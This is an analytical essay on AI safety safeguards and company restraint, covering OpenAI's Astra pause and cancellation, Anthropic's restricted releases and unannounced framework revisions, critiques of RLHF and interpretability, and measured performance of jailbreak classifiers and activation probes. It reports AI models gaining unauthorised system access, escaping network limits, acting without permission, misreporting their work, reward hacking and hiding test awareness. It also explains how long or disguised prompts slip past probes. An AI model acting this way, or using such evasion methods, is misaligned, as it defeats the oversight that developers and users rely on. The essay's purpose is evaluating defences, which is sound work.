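OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI halted part of its work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and wrote the new requirements during the same weeks. This can be read as consistent with the framework, which plainly changed what the company did. But when a company sets a standard after a model is nearly finished, outsiders can't easily tell whether it based the standard on the danger or on the launch date.

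Days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic took the opposite view in a 186-page report, stating that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards set out there. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. On this argument, a company that already has the necessary safeguards gains nothing by pausing.

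The argument holds only if Anthropic knows how capable and how well aligned its models are, and if the safeguards work wherever the models could do harm. There was reason to doubt both. The company was already using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, heavily inside the company for coding, agentic work and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quoted its admission that it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

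Anthropic had also just reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported another from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in all four, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against the safeguards, but they show that a company cannot rely on safeguards during tests that require turning them off. This is a reason to stop such tests until the test environment is secure.

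OpenAI soon had evidence that its August improvements were incomplete. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. She said the model "didn't quite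 meet the bar", according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and keep working on the underlying model.

For supporters of holding back, this decision is more encouraging than the August pause. OpenAI was already running monitors on Astra in production that could stop unauthorised actions, so it had a partial tool for this kind of misbehaviour. It could have argued that the monitors would catch the new model's mistakes, but it made the model's own alignment a condition of release, in line with its statement that nothing can substitute for alignment. However, the reports do not give a measurable standard, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI will apply the same one to the next model. Withholding a new version is also cheaper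 when customers can keep using the old one.

### Restricted access

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was very good at hacking, which helps attackers break into systems but also helps defenders find the weaknesses first. By limiting access to approved users, a company can let defenders start work before it has a safeguard that reliably tells them apart from attackers.

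Anthropic moved toward a wider release in June by offering its next model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. When classifiers on Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, they route it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks and keeps its full ability elsewhere. Anthropic judged these safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. An Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

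OpenAI used both methods for Astra. It began with businesses, and gave the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to more defenders. OpenAI warned that, for everyone else, the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, sometimes slowing or stopping legitimate work, including defensive security.

Restricting access to a model protects against misuse better than against misalignment. Vetting customers reduces the number of attackers who can use the model, but a model that ignores its instructions will do so for trustworthy customers too. Restricting customers' access also does nothing about risks inside the company. Model 2 was closed to the public while Anthropic's own staff used it heavily, and the most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview appeared during internal use. OpenAI's framework covers part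 of this problem by requiring safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity.

### Whether a pause helps careless rivals

Anthropic's argument about competitors is strongest against a full pause. A pause lowers total risk if it removes more danger from the company's own models than it adds by giving less careful rivals more influence. The added danger depends on how long the pause lasts, how close the rivals are, and how much less careful they are.

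A short pause seems to do little harm to a company's competitive position. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed Astra, yet at the release it could still say that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. One analyst warned in August that Anthropic would probably reach human-level general AI first because it had not committed to a pause, but that was a forecast. OpenAI's delay of a few weeks doesn't show what would happen if a company paused for several years, until someone had a fuller solution.

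OpenAI's pause also counts against a stronger objection, that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested this. OpenAI then slowed down on its own, if only briefly and in part, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

Letting each company judge whether its rivals are less careful also creates a problem. Every developer can believe this of the others, and then nobody pauses even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The natural solution is an agreement between developers. Fortune reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries. Anthropic had called for a global pause in June, which is consistent with refusing to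 pause alone. Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Without such an agreement, a company can still choose a less drastic form of restraint. Restricting the most dangerous abilities is a smaller sacrifice than stopping all training, and a short delay to fix a known weakness is a smaller sacrifice than waiting for a complete science of alignment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. But Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long and how robust such efforts are will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

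### Whether the rules survive when they bind

A rule written in advance is useful only if the company doesn't rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic loosened its policy before reaching the levels it thought it could not meet. OpenAI announced in August, while Astra was still on hold, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, though it presented this as an extension to cover new dangers. Before either case, in 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing an earlier commitment around the release of Claude Opus 4.

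*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how openly companies make such changes. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what consequences follow. Zhu then asked whether a reader of only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

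xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. In their accounts, the companies did not mention 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134, they named the commitment or its general class but did not say how it had changed. If both groups count as undisclosed, the total is 64% of the changes.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, and 75% of them weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a separate document or a non-binding section. The companies also added 173 new commitments. By the stricter count, they failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold on how much a model may accelerate AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

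Anthropic's move to its third policy was the largest single revision, with 86 material changes. As Mowshowitz had acknowledged, the company explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, which was its main retreat. But its account did not mention 27 smaller changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

To produce these figures, Zhu used Claude models to code the changes and check the coding, then settled the disputed cases personally, so no other human coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly disclosed a change, though the overall pattern held with a different model. Counting by section of the framework instead of by commitment lowered the undisclosed share from 64% to 49%. The method also gives a minor change the same weight as the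 loss of a promise to pause, and a company can loosen the text of its framework without becoming less strict in practice. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether anyone meant to hide anything.

The findings still weaken the claim that publishing a rule makes it binding, because outsiders can object to a weaker commitment only if they notice it. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, but a company can explain why it revised a document without listing everything it changed. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of the revision that ended its promise to pause, although it does so for most revisions of its policy, including three later ones in April and May 2026.

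## The case that partial tools can do more harm than good

Some critics argue that even if a partial tool stops some of the harm it targets, it also changes what companies, investors and researchers do, and that these changes can do more harm than the tool prevents. They therefore reject the assumption that a safeguard with some effect is better than none, which people who would use partial tools at once and people who would hold models back tend to share.

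### Licence, acceleration and attention

The most direct argument against partial tools is that they lead companies to release models too soon or too widely. A company that would have delayed a dangerous model, or offered it only to vetted customers, adds a classifier and opens the model to everyone. Some attacks then get past the classifier that would not have happened if the company had never added it. If this argument is right, we would expect companies to release models when their safeguards are ready and hold them back when a safeguard is missing or fails. The argument applies only to fairly careful companies, because a reckless company would release the model anyway and do less damage with a classifier than without one.

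Critics also say that safety tools speed up AI development. A chatbot that follows instructions and rarely insults anyone is safer but also easier to sell. Sales attract investment, which brings more powerful models sooner and leaves less time to find a fuller solution. If they are right, the product would have sold much worse without the tool, and no other technique would soon have done the same job.

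Partial tools may also draw attention away from the failures they miss. Companies count the failures that their tools can detect, and researchers prefer problems that come with a tool and a score. If attention does shift this way, measured failures should fall while others persist or grow, and most serious incidents should come from areas that no tool covered. People might also become less careful once they have a tool, which behavioural experiments could test.

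### Training on human feedback

The oldest full debate of this kind is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers used to turn language models into assistants. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The model then produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. Developers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Finally, the assistant answers many new prompts, and training adjusts it toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model lets developers apply a limited number of human judgements to answers that no person has rated.

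Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a model to a task but cannot guarantee safety. Human raters are inconsistent and miss things, the reward model may generalise their preferences wrongly, and nobody can list every harmful ability of a general model. Critics had already gone further, arguing that RLHF hides problems because it trains a model to produce answers that look good to a rater, even when they are bad in ways the rater cannot see. On this view, developers lose the visible symptoms that might have pushed them toward a deeper fix.

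Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, answered the critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers would struggle to work on harder alignment problems until someone had put the basic solution into practice, and that few people would care about a speculative failure of RLHF if nobody had built a system that could exhibit it. He also argued that the engineering would carry over to more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, because these also need a reward learned from an expensive overseer.

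Christiano answered the concern that RLHF hides problems by pointing out that researchers can still train models without it, or with a deliberately weak overseer, and study what goes wrong. He also doubted that visible problems force anyone to look for deep solutions, since a developer with a badly behaved chatbot and no RLHF would try many other hacks first. The critics' case seems to me weakest here, because it depends on developers who lack a tool being patient, and developers under commercial pressure have easier options.

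The dispute over acceleration was harder to settle. Christiano believed that RLHF mattered little to profits, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where much of the debate took place, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and he guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have.

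Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, simple chat service and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought, because Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion 2–5% of the total. Christiano readily accepted this estimate. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka still expected more harm, because he thought this money would go into building general AI more directly than usual and might intensify the race between companies.

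Critics found more evidence in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved so aggressively that Habryka's side of the debate considered it commercially unviable. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone. If so, the comparison with ChatGPT would suggest that RLHF was very valuable. Another participant in the debate noted that users seemed impressed with Character.AI, whose chatbots appeared to rely mostly on prompts and examples of role-play.

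One commenter objected that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, Christiano's early work had achieved nothing. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well, so an inventor who takes credit for bringing the benefits forward cannot dismiss the acceleration as inevitable.

By November 2026 Christiano was far more alarmed about current methods. In the lectures collected in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He called the available fixes "promising but partial" and thought developers should probably slow down. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel,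 2026), he said that better grading and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

This looks a lot like what the critics feared, though Christiano had written in 2023 that simple versions of the approach might prove unworkable. Human feedback is only part of the cause, because the cheating also comes from reinforcement learning on many other kinds of score, including automatic tests of code. The method also worked well enough for a while. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who is very worried about future models, considered most current ones "pretty well aligned". The record supports the charge that training can conceal a failure, but it offers little support for the idea that developers would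 have found something better without RLHF.

### Interpretability

Critics of interpretability research say that it makes people feel they understand models when they don't, and that it takes effort away from more useful work. Most of them do not say that it makes products too attractive.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety, came to regret steering many students into interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) objects to the hope that researchers could list everything a model represents and look for the dangerous parts. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the network may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. A model could also deceive people through the way its parts interact with each other and with the outside world, even if no single part looks suspicious.

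Segerie then listed ways the research could do harm. A researcher who spends hours on a small circuit can gain a strong sense of understanding but no guarantee about anything. Companies can use safety research to make their work on more powerful models look legitimate. Insights into how a model works can help make it faster or more capable, and Segerie thought this was easier than using them for oversight because progress in capability is easier to measure. He also worried about which research topics newcomers chose. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were about interpretability.

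Those numbers show crowding among students, as the attention charge predicts. Whether the crowding did harm depends on what the students would otherwise have done, and Segerie is less persuasive about that than about the crowding.

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has criticised one kind of tool, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) compares this with forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the air. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may take up less than a kilobyte. Any explanation that short must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

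Their AI Frontiers article also reviews a decade of disappointing attempts to explain how models work. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different ones in another dataset. Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in its Chinchilla model, and the explanation weakened when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activity into a few meaningful components, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

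Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons and adjust them directly. Activation probes are closer to this approach than to the one they criticize, so their argument is a stronger objection to waiting for a complete account of a model's mechanisms than to the probes companies now use.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Segerie's essay that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it does not help a company that must decide this month whether to rely on an interpretability tool.

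Later results are a better answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the words must have carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent one could still mislead, and the researchers checked their findings by other means.

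In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the belief that most neurons have no clear role. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reports that a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B found one main function for about 90% of the units examined. Some people at OpenAI called the result a historic advance, while several interpretability researchers were much calmer. Mowshowitz thought the result was important but did not mean anyone would soon solve interpretability.

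The research teams have conceded part of the criticism. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its usefulness. Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later, but Lindsey (2026) gives a reason in *Interpretability team priorities update* that weakens Segerie's case. Segerie expected reading a model's written reasoning to be far easier than examining its internals. Anthropic has since found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, which makes tools that read internal activity more necessary.

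### Safetywashing

A company can also appear to make progress on safety without using any safety tool. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting general improvements in capability as advances in safety. For example, if a larger model scores better on a "truthfulness" test because it makes fewer factual mistakes, the company can advertise the score as a safety achievement even though it only built a larger model.

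To find out which tests allow this, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with higher scores meaning safer. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking, which can range from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

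For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several safety tests correlated more strongly than that with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for a test of ethical knowledge and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences. That result fits the critics' view that RLHF and product improvement are hard to tell apart. About half the safety tests closely tracked capability.

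A safety measure can be misleading because of its formula alone. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. When Ren and colleagues compared models on a general knowledge test, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that leaves out the second term had a 20.1% correlation. A company using the Brier score could therefore report better calibration when its model had only learned more facts.

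Scores on other tests fell as models became more capable. The correlation was −66.8% for avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and −87.5% for lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, correlations ranged from −28% to −43%. This last result is evidence against extending the safetywashing charge to every partial tool, because companies judge classifiers and refusal training largely by how well they resist such attacks, and a company could not raise those scores just by building a larger model.

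The method has limits, some of which Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A meaningless test would also have a low correlation, so a low correlation does not show that a test is good. An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high, because a model that spreads fewer falsehoods is better in that respect whatever the cause. The study covers models from 2024 and leaves out areas without established tests, including transparency and the detection of hidden backdoors. Correlations may also change as developers adopt new training methods. Most importantly for the charge of licensing, the study shows that companies could mislead people with these scores, but it does not measure how often a score has changed a release decision.

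### How testing makes claims acceptable

Spelda and Stritecky, who study security at Charles University in Prague, try to explain why people accept safety claims that the tools cannot support. They borrow from research on how governments handle terrorism and migration. In that research, officials and experts use risk-management routines to establish themselves as authorities on what is dangerous and what is under control. The routines make their claims believable even when the tools behind them are weak.

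On this account, AI companies do something similar with alignment training and red-teaming. They train a model, pay people to attack it, train it again on the failures, and announce further research into what remains. The cycle can improve the model, but it cannot test everything. Even simple software has more possible paths than anyone could check, so testers must infer its reliability from a sample, which requires assumptions about errors they haven't seen. A general chatbot is even harder to test. Red-teaming also has no fixed definition, so a company can choose what to test and whom to hire. Spelda and Stritecky draw on earlier work that warned red-teaming could become "security theater".

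They think red-teaming helped persuade officials that alignment training and testing were sufficient, and they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave red-teaming a prominent role. The next administration rescinded the order in January 2025. They would prefer that more people take part in testing. They would also prefer small models built for one task, such as matching candidates to jobs, because testers could cover more of what those models do.

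The argument explains how people might use a partial tool to justify a release without lying about the tool's error rate. It is less convincing as evidence that partial tools cause harm. The order shows that officials valued red-teaming, but they might have asked for even less if companies had had no tests to offer. Testing is also not pure theatre, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it overstepped its instructions.

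### Harm with the tool and without it

A critic who claims that a tool does more harm than good has to compare what happens with the tool to what would happen without it. Pointing to the attacks that a classifier misses is not enough, because without the classifier the company might have released the model with no protection at all.

Whether a misuse classifier does more harm than good depends on how likely the company was to hold the model back without one. Let *H* be the harm from misuse if the company releases the model without a classifier, *m* the share of that harm that gets past the classifier, and *p* the chance that the company would have held the model back if it had no classifier. If the company releases the model with the classifier, the expected harm is *mH*. If it has no classifier, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. The classifier therefore makes things worse only if *p* is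 greater than 1 − *m*. If the classifier lets through 5% of the harm, *p* must be above 95% for it to make things worse. If poor coverage raises that share to 43%, the threshold falls to 57%.

The critics' case is stronger when a release also brings dangers that the classifier doesn't address, such as a model that ignores its instructions. If those dangers also amount to *H*, the expected harm is *mH* + *H* with the classifier and 2(1 − *p*)*H* without it. A classifier that lets through 5% then does net harm if the company would have been more than 47.5% likely to hold the model back without it. The charges of licensing and misplaced attention support each other because a good score on one danger may lead a company to accept all the others.

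These figures apply only if withholding a model prevents the harm permanently. If the company would have released the model with the same classifier six months later, withholding it prevents only six months of harm. That weakens the critics' case, unless the company or the public would have used the time to prepare.

Nobody has measured *p*, but companies' rules give some idea of it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company could not have released Claude Opus 4 as it did without stronger protections, so those protections allowed the release. OpenAI's Astra is a similar case. At companies that never said when weak safeguards would stop a launch, *p* is probably much lower, and even a mediocre classifier is likely to help. A strict rule raises *p*, but it should also require a better tool before the company goes ahead. The critics' argument is therefore most plausible for a company that would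 delay a model for lack of a safeguard but would accept a poor one.

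## How well the tools work, singly and together

To judge whether its classifier does more good than harm, a company needs to know how much harmful traffic it misses. This is hard to measure from real traffic because so little of it is harmful.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. That makes about 5,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, there would be about 38,000 false alarms a day, and only about one flag in 400 would be right. Anthropic has reported both false-alarm rates for versions of its own classifiers.

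The company can block every flagged exchange or ask staff to review it. Blocking immediately stops the 95 harmful exchanges but also about 5,000 harmless ones. If staff spend five minutes on each flag, the company needs about 53 people working eight-hour days at the lower rate and nearly 400 at the higher one. Reviewers can look at the account and its history, but by then the user has the answer, unless the service held it back. Blocking is therefore better where a single answer could do serious damage, and review is better for harm that builds up over many messages.

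A company can also block first and investigate afterwards. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Singh (2026) explains in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that such work can also help develop vaccines. This project was particularly worrying because it was linked to a military research institute, while the application described the researchers as civilians. Anthropic banned the accounts.

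The misses are harder to study. In the example, the classifier lets through five harmful exchanges a day among almost 10 million harmless ones. If the company checked a random 5% of unflagged activity, as OpenAI does, the sample would contain only one missed exchange about every four days. Developers therefore estimate miss rates mainly from attacks they stage themselves.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

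Anthropic has published detailed tests of two generations of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. It allows explaining school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote questions and answers for each category, and the team translated, paraphrased and disguised them to add variety. The team trained one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's answers on these examples. The second scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, the team can change the constitution and generate new examples.

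Anthropic's team was most worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers would need reliable help with most of them. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method of extracting answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, some people extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

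This prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. The team then trained classifiers better suited to a product and tested them with automated attacks about chemical weapons. The model refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. The strongest evidence from human attackers therefore comes from the prototype, not from the system with the tolerable refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

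### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra cost and refusals limited where Anthropic could use the system. Tests also found attacks that worked because the old classifiers judged questions and answers separately. The team replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the user's message and then reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This change more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the older design.

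To reduce computation, the team added an activation probe as a first check. The probe scores every exchange using activations from all of Claude's layers. The exchange goes ahead unless the score rises above a threshold, in which case a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, checks it. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and refuses only if the combined score is high enough. As in OpenAI's monitoring system, a flag from the probe only triggers a further check, so the team could set the probe's threshold low.

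Training the probe was difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score each word as it appears. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and a probe trained to label every word of it harmful would also flag harmless openings. The team focused training on the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm.

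Anthropic measured refusals by running the system in a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. On the imaginary service above, the second classifier would process about 550,000 exchanges a day, and the system would refuse about 5,000.

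A shadow deployment is a good way to measure how many ordinary users a safeguard would obstruct and how much the safeguard would cost. It is much less informative about how many harmful exchanges the safeguard misses, since nobody knows which of the exchanges it let through were harmful. It also can't show how attackers will adapt, because the safeguard doesn't refuse their requests and so gives them no reason to try something else.

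Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost of safeguard (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
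| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier uses about 40 times as much computation as the final system, and the older design uses about 29 times as much. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4 uses. The final system's refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% the team measured when it rebuilt the older design. Anthropic describes an 87% drop because it compares the final system with a rate of 0.38%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

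The robustness figure depends on very few events. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. If the final system were as weak as the older design, we would expect about four discoveries in that many attempts, and would see one or none about 12% of the time. The result is decent evidence that the final system is stronger than the older design, but hardly any evidence that it is stronger than the two-stage design, for which we would expect about two discoveries. The rounds also differed, because the team had replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000 before testing the two-stage designs.

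An average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, tested alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biologists send one exchange in 200 and receive all the false refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% means the service wrongly refuses a tenth of their requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks on the model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests Anthropic thought most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

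These rates apply only when the classifiers are on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes 133 million exchanges with contractors in which they were off.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind used probes on a harder problem, detecting requests for help with hacking. A request to break into a website can look much like a request to test one's own, and both resemble ordinary programming. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to read the model's activations while it processed a user's prompt, without examining its answers.

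Probes trained on short prompts failed badly on long ones. The simplest kind gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score +5 and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2, and the probe flags it. If someone places the same request among 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe doesn't flag it. In the tests, this kind of probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, and one that learned to give some tokens more weight than others missed 88%.

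The team's selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so it judges a text by its worst passage instead of its average. It missed only 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained without any long prompts. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer text gives the probe more chances to raise one. One of the rejected designs caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also gave good results, but it cost 22 times as much.

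Like Anthropic, the team then combined a probe with a language model. The probe handles the clear cases at either end of its scale and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted to act as a classifier. A combination of the two made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the safer conclusion is that it did about as well. The error score counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That makes sense for a product in which attacks are rare, but it means a tool can score well while missing many attacks.

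On its own, the selected probe missed 8.6% of plain, short attacks, the same share as Flash. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash. Of the attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

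The probe also flagged 0.7% of harmless coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. At 0.7%, the imaginary service would wrongly flag about 70,000 exchanges a day, which is too many to block but manageable if each flag only triggers a second check. Google used the findings when it put probes into its Gemini products. The probes' much higher miss rates don't show that they are worse than Anthropic's safeguard, because the two companies tested different dangers with different attacks.

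### Setting a threshold and keeping it right

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a company has to choose one, usually high enough to keep false alarms low.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that monitors with high AUROCs can still miss many cases at a set alarm threshold. On two tests, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms. On a third test, which involved AI agents, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases at its 5% setting. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced almost 20%. The agent test had slightly fewer positive cases than the researchers had required in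 advance, so they treated it as inconclusive.

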